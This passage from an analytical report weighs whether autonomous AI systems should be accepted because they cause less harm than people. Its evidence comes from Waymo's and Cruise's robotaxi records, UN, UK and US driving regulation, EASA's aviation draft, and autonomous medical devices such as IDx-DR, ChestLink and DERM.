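3. Society should therefore accept the AI.

The argument suits learned systems because nobody has to specify correct behaviour or trace it to code. It only requires counting the harm, which is feasible where people cause harm often. The robotaxi company Waymo estimates that human drivers in its cities have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. A car that drove 800,000 miles without one would have shown, at 95% confidence, that it has fewer injury crashes than they do. Airlines have roughly one fatal accident in every five million flights, so the same test of an AI that replaced the pilots would take about 15 million flights.

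Driverless cars are the main test of the argument. Waymo's cars carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. Remote staff can help a car in a confusing situation, so Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, does not consider the cars autonomous, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). But staff who wait for a request can't prevent a collision that is two seconds away, so the car makes the most urgent safety decisions alone.

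Both premises can be disputed. Governments tolerate human driving, but they also license drivers, prosecute reckless ones and spend money on safer roads. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of an association of American state safety officials complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless "while quietly accepting" the deaths that human drivers cause. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* defends the second premise against the journalist David Zipper. Zipper's *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026) adds that there are many better ways to prevent fatal crashes, even if the cars turn out to be safer.

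The conclusion also doesn't follow from the two premises alone. The AI might put different people at risk, or the developer might be able to make it even safer at little cost. In that case, Britain's ALARP test would require the improvement.

### Waymo's record on city streets

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with the crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts in the first two rows follow from its published percentages.

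| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury crash in which one vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The human figures come from police crash reports and official mileage data for the same areas. Waymo leaves out freeways and counts its own crashes regardless of fault. Crashes are more common in dense districts, so it weights the human rate towards the places where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

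The comparison does not adjust for time of day, and it combines every version of the software since the service began. Reimer objects that the cars and their software keep changing, so old miles may be weak evidence about the current car. Waymo replies that most of the miles are recent and that splitting them by version would leave too few crashes to analyse. Both points are fair, but the reply doesn't rule out a dangerous fault in the latest update.

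An independent study supports the direction of the result. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. For *Rise of the machines*, they read the reports of 736 crashes involving various companies' automated vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. That is 68% fewer per mile (margin of error 60% to 75%) than human drivers had on non-freeway roads in the same areas. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent.

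The two studies give very different injury crash rates for human drivers. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Part of the gap comes from unreported crashes, and much of the rest is probably because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area rather than the streets where Waymo drives most. Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 90% lower than its human benchmark and 47% lower than Teoh and colleagues' figure.

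Teoh and colleagues list other reasons for caution. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. In 31 of the 64 crashes, the Waymo was empty, so fewer people could get hurt. The empty cars probably don't explain most of the benefit, because Waymo's comparison also found an 82% reduction in crashes that set off an airbag, and those don't depend on whether anyone is aboard. Teoh and colleagues still warn that a lower crash rate than that of human drivers does not by itself make a driverless service "safe".

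### Too few miles to judge deaths

In 2025, 1.10 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). At that rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over the 271.3 million miles that Waymo's cars have covered.

Data from Teoh and colleagues give a higher figure. They counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, equivalent to about six over the distance Waymo has driven. This count is the better match for Waymo's record because it includes every vehicle in a fatal crash, whoever was to blame. But it also includes faster roads than the ones Waymo mostly uses, so six is probably too high.

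Waymo's cars have been in at least two fatal crashes during those miles. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing one person. That September, in Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and another car then hit the motorcyclist (Boing Boing, 2025). Neither account suggests that the Waymo was at fault, but the figures for human drivers also include crashes in which the driver was not to blame.

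If Waymo's cars were exactly as deadly as human drivers, the chance of two or fewer fatal crashes would be about 42% if three were expected and about 6% if six were expected. Neither figure is below the 5% usually required for statistical significance. Waymo also says it hasn't driven enough miles to judge fatal crashes separately. Even with no deaths, its mileage would have fallen just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated were needed.

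The large drop in serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely, especially since Waymo's cars don't speed and have no driver who could be drunk or looking at a phone. But that inference relies on the cars causing about as many deaths per serious injury as human drivers do. A rare software error at high speed could kill several people without a series of lesser injuries beforehand as a warning.

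The comparison was even less informative when Waymo was deciding whether to launch. In 2020, the first year of its public service in Phoenix, its cars drove 74,000 miles without a driver. Human drivers would have had about 0.14 injury crashes over that distance, so a record of no injury crashes would have shown almost nothing. A crash record can justify expanding a service, but not launching it. Waymo says its safety case, which it completes before releasing a new configuration, has to establish that the car is safe enough. The crash record then serves as a check on that judgment.

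### The comparison in UN and British law

Lawmakers have adopted the comparison with a human driver as a standard, but they ask for other evidence that a car meets it. In 2026, members of the United Nations agreed on approval rules for automated cars. *UN-Zulassungsregeln für autonome Autos*, in the trade magazine Autohaus, sums up the rules as "at least as safe as a human" and describes the driving skill they require as modest.

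The rules rely on three kinds of evidence. The manufacturer submits a safety case, the authorities audit how the company manages safety, and the manufacturer monitors its cars in service and reports problems. At the start there is little or no crash record, so the argument that the car is safer than a human driver has to rest on the safety case. Monitoring then shows whether the cars are as safe as the safety case claimed. The authorities can therefore discover that an approved car is less safe than a human driver, but only after it has been on the road.

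The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher standard than the average driver. It requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and British roads safer with these vehicles than without them. The first aim leaves out of the comparison the drunk, sleepy and distracted drivers who lower the average. The second covers effects on traffic as a whole, so a careful robotaxi that caused other drivers to crash could still fall short.

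The British standard is hard to express as a crash rate because nobody knows how many miles careful drivers travel or how often they crash. Waymo has had the same problem with its own model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the road, because official data do not separately count the miles people drive in that state.

Engineers can instead compare an AI with a careful driver in particular situations. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its car in place of the drivers. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This method doesn't require the missing mileage, but it only tests situations in which people crashed, so it can't reveal mistakes that only an AI would make.

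### Permits and self-certification in the United States

A robotaxi service can begin in the United States without any authority accepting a comparable safety case for the whole country. Carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which largely concern equipment rather than driving skill, and states decide who may operate without a driver. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for driverless testing and for deployment, and it can restrict them later, as *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) describes.

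This system produced the evidence needed for the comparative argument, since Waymo could not have driven 271 million miles without permission to start. It also meant that people shared the road with the cars before anyone knew how the cars would compare with human drivers.

American rules also make the comparison hard to check. Companies have to report crashes to the federal regulator but not the miles they drive. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate how often other companies' cars crash. Waymo's figures don't show how safe another company's cars are, because that company's software may be much worse.

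### Cruise's suspension in 2023

In September 2023 Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary and Waymo's main rival in San Francisco, published its own comparison. It reported that its cars had 65% fewer collisions over their first million driverless miles than human ride-hail drivers had in similar conditions. About a week later, on 2 October, one of its cars was in a crash and dragged a woman along the road.

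The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It found the cars unsafe for public operation and said that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise admitted that a report it sent to federal investigators left out the dragging. After the suspension, Cruise stopped driverless operation nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The crash did little to change Cruise's average, since one more collision over a million miles would barely affect a 65% reduction. But it exposed a fault that let the car pull over after a collision without establishing whether someone was underneath. A careful driver who had just hit a pedestrian would stop and look. Engineers could have foreseen this hazard without crash statistics by asking what the car should do after it hits someone.

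The omission from Cruise's report also damaged the comparison. The argument depends on an accurate count of harm, and the company that benefits from a low count supplies most of the data. Waymo reduces this problem by publishing data that outsiders can match with federal crash reports, although those reports also come from Waymo.

### California's freeway bar

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. On 5 November 2026, three of its driverless cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo appeared to try to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* quotes the DMV's finding that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they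 kept driving into areas where people were working.

Similar incidents in May had led to an earlier restriction, a nationwide pause in freeway rides and a recall of nearly 4,000 cars. Waymo made corrections and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones. After the November order, Waymo again paused all driverless freeway rides. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. The company continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets and said the recent incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

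The bar is consistent with the finding of 82% fewer injury crashes, because that comparison covers only city streets. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a separate freeway comparison. A developer who used the city record to justify freeway driving would be comparing two different tasks. Nobody was hurt in the incursions, so they would not have affected an injury count on any road.

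Suppose, though, that Waymo did have a good freeway record, and that its cars killed two people, both road workers in closed lanes, over a distance in which human drivers would have killed six. If the company knew that its cars entered closed lanes and could prevent it, the four lives saved would be no reason to accept the two deaths, because it could fix the fault and still save the four. A good average is a reason to prefer the AI to a human driver, but it doesn't justify leaving a specific hazard that the developer can foresee and reduce.

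Human drivers are subject to the same rule. Police will stop someone who drives into a closed construction zone, even if that person has driven for 30 years without an accident. An AI also repeats its errors in a way people do not. One person ignoring a closure suggests little about other drivers, but every Waymo with the same software may share the fault that led three cars into the closure on Route 101.

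According to Smart Cities Dive, the head of GHSA argues that regulators should judge this technology by data from millions of miles instead of overreacting to an "isolated incident". This is a sound objection to shutting down a whole service over one unlucky crash. It is a much weaker objection to the ban on freeway driving, because the incidents had recurred after a correction and the DMV did not restrict city driving.

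Under the restriction, some passengers will travel by freeway with a human driver instead. If Waymo's cars are safer on freeways overall, some people may suffer injuries that the cars would have prevented. Nobody can estimate how many without a freeway comparison. The DMV will keep the restriction until Waymo shows that its corrections work. Waymo therefore needs evidence about how its cars handle closures and emergency vehicles, because a better average safety record won't be enough.

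### Which human is the benchmark

Waymo compares its cars with all the drivers in an area to measure the cars' effect on present conditions. Streetsblog USA (2026) calls that bar "way too low". A comparison with sober, attentive people, professional drivers or people in modern cars would be more demanding.

Waymo's cars have few enough injury crashes on city streets to beat a much stricter benchmark than the average driver. If careful drivers had half as many injury crashes as the average driver, Waymo's cars would still have 64% fewer than the careful drivers. An insurance study over 25 million miles found that Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from recent model years, and 92% fewer than human-driven cars of all ages.

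Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, quotes an Impact NYC report that compared Waymo with the professional drivers of New York's taxis and other for-hire cars. It found that Waymo had fewer injury crashes but a significantly higher rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Miller rejects this finding. The result of any such comparison could easily change, because Waymo's own count includes only about three serious crashes, and a small change in what counts as serious could double that number. Waymo says that no public data on professional drivers would support a full comparison.

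Reimer accepts the safety of human drivers as a starting point but thinks robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" as they spread. This is partly a prediction about public trust. ALARP also supports it, because a company with one piece of software can correct a fault in thousands of cars at once, whereas nobody can quickly retrain every human driver. That makes further improvements cheaper, so regulators can reasonably expect more of them.

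### New victims and shifted risks

Even if an AI halves the number of deaths, it may kill some people whom no human driver would have killed. The woman dragged by the Cruise car might have escaped her later injuries if a person had been driving. People saved by safer driving never learn that they would have been hurt, so their interests are easy to overlook.

*AI vs. Human Drivers*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier, quotes a comparison with medicine, in which a company testing a cancer drug cannot excuse a death in the trial by pointing out that cancer kills people anyway. The analogy is a good argument for independent oversight and for deciding in advance what would stop the trial. It is less convincing as an argument against driverless cars altogether, since regulators approve drugs that harm some patients when the benefits are much larger. However, pedestrians have no say over which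 cars are on the street, unlike patients, who can refuse a drug.

Philip Koopman, the main author of UL 4600, considers Waymo's claims overstated and thinks it will take years to learn the overall effect on safety. He expects society to compare robotaxis with people one incident at a time. Waymo does fairly well by this test too. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. Repeatedly driving into marked closures is much harder to defend, because a careful driver would not do it.

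An AI can also lower the total risk while raising it for one group, and only separate results for that group would show this. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than that of human drivers, but this was based on only three crashes. The true rate could have been anywhere from 62% lower than the human rate to more than three times as high. In Waymo's larger data set, its cars had nine injury crashes involving cyclists, where human drivers would have had 65. This largely removes the concern on the streets the data covers.

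Some apparent shifts in risk come from how researchers count crashes. Gizmodo cites a study in which automated vehicles had fewer accidents overall but 5.25 times the human rate at dawn and dusk, and nearly twice the human rate when turning. Such ratios can mislead if the researchers have data on crashes but not on miles driven. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) explains that when one type of crash falls by more than the total, the remaining types together make up a larger share of crashes, even if they also fall. In Waymo's data, rear-end crashes rise from about 17% of injury crashes to 48%, although their number falls by almost half.

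Robotaxis could also add traffic. At 18% of the human injury-crash rate, they would have to drive more than five miles for each human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes increased. But a robotaxi trip that would otherwise have been made by train replaces no human driving, so any crash on it adds to the total. Waymo's per-mile comparison cannot show this effect, which is one reason the British aim of safer roads overall is useful.

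Waymo also argues against waiting for a much safer car. It cites a RAND Corporation study which found that introducing automated cars when they were only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting years for a much better version. This argument is persuasive if early use helps developers improve the cars and regulators act on the hazards it reveals. It would be less persuasive if an avoidable accident turned the public against the technology, as one turned the public against Cruise.

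### EASA's credit for net safety benefit

Aviation certification has traditionally considered the harm a system could do if it failed, without giving credit for accidents it might prevent. According to mefby, EASA's draft concept paper would change this for AI by letting EASA lower the AI's required assurance level by one step if the applicant demonstrates that the AI makes operations safer overall.

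Suppose an AI warns pilots about other aircraft on the runway, and the harm from a wrong or missing warning would normally put it at level C. If the applicant showed that the warnings prevent far more accidents than they cause, EASA could accept level D's less demanding work. The applicant would still have to analyse the AI's failures and show that it meets its requirements, but with less evidence.

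The draft does not allow this credit where a failure could be catastrophic, or let it lower the assurance level below a fixed floor, and a dedicated EASA board judges each claim. An AI that landed airliners alone would get no credit, however many lives it might save, because a single error could kill everyone on board. Under the proposal, EASA would ask for somewhat less evidence because of the comparison with the person, whereas in the simple form of the argument that comparison is sufficient.

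Applicants may also find the benefit hard to demonstrate, because aviation accidents are rare. The draft allows them to gather data through shadow operation, but even thousands of flights would probably include no accident for the AI to prevent. They would have to count warning signs that occur more often, such as two aircraft coming too close on a runway, and show that reducing these reduces accidents. They would also have to count false alarms, since a pilot who abandons a safe landing because of one takes on the risk of another approach.

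## Medical devices that decide without a clinician

Medical regulators have authorised a few learned systems that give a result without a clinician checking the image. Errors by a diagnostic device usually harm one patient at a time, often slowly, unlike errors by an AI that lands airliners. These exceptions show when it is easier to justify letting a system decide alone.

### IDx-DR: one disease, two answers

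Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the small blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes. More than 24,000 Americans lose vision to it each year (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*). Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of American diabetics have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. IDx-DR, an autonomous AI system that diagnoses the condition, moves the examination to the family doctor's office. In April 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in any field of medicine. Its maker, Digital Diagnostics, has since renamed it LumineticsCore (*Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*).

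A member of the office staff takes two pictures of each retina. One algorithm checks their quality and prompts for new ones if necessary. A second decides whether the patient has more than mild retinopathy, which includes swelling at the centre of the retina. The patient is then either referred to an eye care professional or screened again in 12 months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018). The family doctor passes on the result but usually can't question it, so the AI in effect makes the diagnosis.

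The developers could specify more of this task than the weld reader's developers can. Doctors have known the signs of the disease for over a century, and separate detectors look for several of them, such as small haemorrhages and fatty deposits. Another learned component combines the findings into one answer. An assessor can therefore check whether each detector finds its own kind of damage, but no engineer wrote the rule that combines their findings.

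### The trial of 900 patients

The developers locked the software before the trial, and an outside firm controlled access to it so that they could not change it. Between January and July 2017, ten primary care practices enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy. The operators had never photographed eyes before and received four hours of training. Of the 900 patients, 819 had both an AI result and a reference diagnosis to compare it with.

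The reference diagnosis came from a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin. Professional photographers took stereoscopic pictures that covered more than twice as much of the retina as the AI's images, and a separate scan measured the retina's thickness. Three experienced readers, who did not know the AI's answer, graded the photographs by majority vote. The researchers could therefore judge the AI against better evidence than it had received, which is rarely possible for a weld without cutting it open.

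| AI's result | Disease present (198 patients) | Disease absent (621 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Refer to a specialist | 173 | 65 |
| Screen again in 12 months | 25 | 556 |

The trial had recruited extra patients with poorly controlled diabetes to get enough cases. After statistical adjustment for this, the AI's sensitivity (the share of diseased patients it found) was 87.2%, and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it cleared) was 90.7%.

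Both results beat the targets of 85% and 82.5% that the company had discussed with the FDA. But the confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial did not establish that the true figure is above 85%. The formal test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, and 198 diseased patients were enough for that. Showing that the AI misses fewer than one case in 1,000 would have taken about 3,000 diseased patients, with no misses.

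Another 40 patients had no complete reference diagnosis. If the AI had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%. For 33 more, the AI could not get good enough images, and ten of them had the disease. The FDA's conditions require the doctor to retest or refer such patients, so poor images do not lead to a false all-clear.

An almost identical version had a sensitivity of 97% in the laboratory. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to a stricter reference diagnosis, pictures taken by novices and a less selective choice of patients. A regulator relying on the laboratory figure would have expected the AI to miss three cases in 100, but it missed about 13.

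### Why the FDA accepted one missed case in eight

A protective function that failed this often would not reach even the lowest integrity level of IEC 61508, which allows fewer than one failure in ten demands. That standard does not govern diagnostic devices, but the comparison shows that the FDA authorised IDx-DR for reasons other than a low error rate.

Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the FDA's reasoning. The main risk is that a false all-clear delays treatment. Retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so later screenings would give more chances to find it, and diabetics should also see an eye specialist regularly. A false alarm leads only to an examination the patient should have had anyway.

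However, if the AI misses a patient today, it will probably miss the same patient tomorrow. In a separate study, 24 people went through the whole procedure ten times, and the AI gave 23 of them the same result every time. Testing again in a year helps mainly because the disease may have become easier to see. The trial supports this, because the AI found every patient whose retinal damage had reached the more advanced stages, including all 16 with the most severe form. But it missed three of the 19 cases of swelling at the centre of the retina that the thickness scan revealed.

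Next year's test is therefore a slow safeguard, and the AI decides alone about patients who never return or whose sight deteriorates before that test. There is a tension in the FDA's argument, because the safeguard relies on patients returning but the device is most useful to people who skip eye examinations. Testing at the family doctor's office makes it easier to return, and someone who would otherwise have had no examination is still better off. But a patient who skips the specialist because of a false all-clear could be worse off. The trial measured the accuracy of the diagnosis and did not follow patients to see whether fewer lost their sight.

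The restrictions on the device follow from the same reasoning. Drug Discovery and Development reports that doctors should not use it on pregnant patients, because retinopathy can progress very rapidly during pregnancy. The FDA also requires a warning that the device does not screen for other diseases. In the trial, 11 patients had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the AI referred only five of them. It was not built to detect this sign, but an eye specialist would have been expected to.

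Among the trial patients recruited in the ordinary way, about 19% had the disease. In 1,000 such patients, the AI would refer about 244, including 169 with the disease, and clear about 756, including 25 with the disease. Abràmoff and colleagues cite older studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found between 33% and 73% of cases. At those rates, ophthalmologists would miss between 52 and 130 cases among the same 1,000 patients. The comparison with a human is unusually favourable to the AI here, even without counting the patients whom no specialist would have seen.

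The maker also accepts liability by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. This reassures family doctors who cannot check the result and gives the maker a financial reason to reduce errors, but it adds no evidence about how often errors occur. The maker says more than 1,000 clinics have deployed the device.

### Later devices and updates

The 2018 decision gave later developers a recognised precedent, which AI for nuclear plants still lacks. The FDA created a new category for retinal diagnostic software and set out its requirements, so later applicants knew what they had to show. The requirements include a hazard analysis, clinical testing under realistic conditions, training for operators and a plan for handling changes. For AEYE-DS, a rival system that the FDA cleared in 2022, Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* lists preset thresholds of 82% for sensitivity and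 87% for specificity. The system achieved about 93% and 91% in 531 people. Its developers have since published three trials with more than 1,200 patients in total (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*).

Stored pictures made it easier to update IDx-DR. According to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, the maker ran the new version on pictures from 850 participants in the original trial. Sensitivity was 87.7%, compared with 87.4% for the old version. This is a reasonable way to show that an update didn't make the device worse, provided that the developers did not use those pictures to improve it. The stored pictures wouldn't work for testing a different camera. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new study at eight practices, which the maker ran when it paired its AI with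 a handheld camera that takes one picture of each eye and covers less of the retina.

### ChestLink and the normal chest X-ray

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022. It reports a chest X-ray by itself only if it classifies the image as normal, and leaves all the others to a radiologist. "Normal" is a much broader claim than "no more than mild retinopathy", because it rules out tumours, infections, broken ribs, a collapsed lung and any other abnormality a chest X-ray might show.

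Oxipit lets ChestLink clear only the X-rays it classifies as normal with very high confidence. Plesner and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested it retrospectively on X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. Specialists judged 1,100 of the images abnormal, and ChestLink correctly held back 1,090 of them (99.1%). Because the threshold was so strict, it cleared only 120 of the 429 normal images.

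However, ten of the 130 images that ChestLink called normal were abnormal, or one in 13. The researchers classed only one of the ten abnormalities as critical. Most of these hospital patients had abnormal chest images, so the share of "normal" results that were wrong would be lower among healthier people. The radiologists' original reports had identified only about 72% of the abnormal images, although radiologists may deliberately omit harmless or already known findings.

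Before ChestLink reports alone at a hospital, Oxipit runs it on the hospital's old images and then lets it work under radiologists' supervision. A European certificate permits the sale of the device, but national rules can still prevent it from reporting alone. British rules on medical radiation, for example, require a suitably trained person to evaluate every X-ray.

### DERM and suspicious moles

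DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, assesses close-up photographs of skin lesions that a doctor has referred as possible cancers. It can clear lesions it classifies as benign without a dermatologist's review, and it refers the rest to specialists. In 2025 it obtained European certification in Class III, the highest risk class for medical devices, which is appropriate because a wrong result could send a patient home with a melanoma.

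In the same year NICE, the body that advises the National Health Service (NHS) on treatments and technologies, recommended DERM for use while the NHS collects more evidence over three years. More than 20 NHS organisations were already using it. In many of them, a dermatologist at first reviewed the lesions that DERM classified as benign, but some, such as Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London, later stopped this review. NICE wanted more evidence on people with black or brown skin, who were rare in the existing studies.

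An evidence review for NICE estimated that DERM detects about 96% of cancers and correctly clears about 65% of benign lesions. Suppose 100 of 1,000 referred lesions are cancerous. DERM would miss four of the cancers and clear 585 of the benign lesions. About one cleared patient in 150 would have cancer, and more than half of the appointments would become unnecessary. The harm from a missed cancer depends on its type. Basal cell carcinoma, the most common skin cancer, grows slowly and rarely spreads, but a few months' delay in treating a melanoma can be serious.

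### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot that goes beyond diagnosis by letting an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions without a doctor. The pilot runs under a state programme that can relax rules for AI experiments, so it does not amount to FDA approval. It covers about 190 common drugs and excludes riskier ones such as opioid painkillers. The AI can only continue a treatment that a doctor has already chosen, and it passes doubtful cases to a doctor. Doctronic took out malpractice insurance for the system.

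Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the AI handles that class alone. This can catch an obvious fault, but even if the doctors found no serious errors, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 12 in every 1,000 renewals have one. Doctors may also disagree about whether a renewal was right, whereas the patients in the retinopathy trial had a reference diagnosis. A pharmacist still dispenses the drug and may notice a dangerous dose or combination, but probably would not notice that the patient's kidneys have begun to fail.

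The FDA does not normally publish the device applications it turns down, so nobody outside the agency can say how many similar systems failed to win approval.

### What the approved systems have in common

| System | What it decides alone | If it is unsure or finds a problem | Who might still catch a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | The patient can wait a year for another test | An eye specialist examines the patient | Whoever does the next test |
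| ChestLink | The chest X-ray is normal | A radiologist reads it | The doctor who requested it, if symptoms persist |
| DERM | The lesion is benign | A dermatologist reviews it | The patient, if the lesion changes |
| Doctronic | The prescription can continue | A doctor decides | The pharmacist |

All four systems can refer a case to a clinician, which takes time and may cause some worry but does little other harm. Referral is their safe state, and it also lets developers accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses. ChestLink does this the most, referring nearly three-quarters of the normal images.

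IDx-DR fits the other favourable conditions best. It answers one narrow question, a better examination can establish the right answer, and a mistake usually does harm slowly enough for someone to correct it. DERM also answers a narrow question, but hospitals rarely biopsy lesions that look harmless, so many of its benign results lack firm confirmation. ChestLink answers a broad question, and its results are usually judged against radiologists' opinions. A missed melanoma or a wrong prescription may do permanent harm.

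The approvals are therefore consistent with the explanation for why sole authority is difficult. None of these developers had to show that serious errors happen less than once in 10,000 cases. They could win acceptance with error rates of several percent because a later examination, a returning patient or another professional might still prevent the worst outcome. This safeguard is weaker than a radiographer who reads every film, but stronger than any the weld reader would have as the only inspector of a reactor vessel.

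### Why "no disease" is the hardest answer to approve

Specialists usually discover a screening device's false alarms within weeks, so these errors are routinely counted. But a patient whose disease the device misses goes home, and no one has a reason to look again, so misses stay hidden unless researchers examine the people the device cleared.

Giving every participant the full reference examination is expensive when the disease is rare. The IDx-DR trial did this, even for people the AI cleared, which was feasible because about a quarter of the participants had the disease. If only one person in 200 had had it, the trial would have needed nearly 40,000 participants to find the same 198 cases.

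A negative result can also imply more than the developer tested. A patient who hears that the eye test was fine may not realise that nobody checked for glaucoma. The FDA therefore requires IDx-DR's label to warn against using it for other diseases. The developer of a device that classifies whole images as normal can't narrow the claim in this way, and so has to show that the device recognises conditions that may each appear only a few times in the test data.

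An all-clear may be worse than no test if it leads someone to ignore a new symptom. The amount of harm depends on what patients and their doctors do with the result, so accuracy figures alone cannot measure it.

### Mammograms still have a reader

Breast screening looks like a good candidate for an AI that decides alone, because the question is narrow, a biopsy can confirm a cancer, and a doubtful scan can go to a radiologist. The best evidence, however, concerns AI that works alongside radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. For half of them, an AI scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read the lower-risk scans and two read the highest-risk ones, with the AI's marks to help them. For the other half, two radiologists read every scan without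 AI.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed before the next screening | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

False alarms did not increase, and interim results had shown that radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. But most of the gain in sensitivity came from the extra cancers found at screening. The number found afterwards fell by only 11, which could have been chance. Because the researchers assigned women to the groups at random, both should have had similar numbers of cancers. The 65 additional cancers in the AI group probably include some that doctors would otherwise have found years later and some that would never have caused harm.

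The trial cannot show what would happen if nobody read the low-risk scans, because a radiologist read every one. The saving came from removing the second reader. Researchers could use the stored risk scores to count the cancers that radiologists found in low-risk scans, and so estimate how many the AI would have missed. They still wouldn't know how much the delayed diagnosis would have harmed those women. The Mirai results discussed earlier are a reason for caution, since about a quarter of the cancers were in scans that model would have ruled out.

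A direct trial would have to leave some women's scans unread and follow those women until cancers appeared. It would also have to be very large, since even with about 53,000 women in each group, the Swedish researchers could not tell whether a 12% difference in later cancers was real.

An AI reading breast scans by itself in Sweden would also have to meet a higher standard than IDx-DR did, because it would replace good care in which two radiologists already read each woman's scans. Many of the diabetics whom IDx-DR serves would otherwise have had no eye examination that year. A country with too few radiologists to offer breast screening might reasonably reach a different decision on the same evidence.

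### Britain's plan for staged authorisation

*National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) proposes a way to gather evidence before a device receives full authority. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's medical device regulator, set up the independent commission that produced the report. The commission heard from more than 12,000 people over a year.

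MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares the commission's proposal to the L-plates on learner drivers' cars. A new model would enter use under close supervision and tight limits, and would have to demonstrate its safety and performance there before the MHRA granted fuller authorisation. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds that this supervised use could take place at healthcare providers that have shown they are ready for AI, with extra risk controls. Monitoring would continue throughout the device's life, and the MHRA would gain stronger enforcement powers, including fines.

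The government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations on 6 October 2026 (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI*, 2026). The same day, the MHRA invited applications for a new phase of its AI Airlock programme, which will focus on monitoring devices in use (Health Research Authority, *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published*, 2026).

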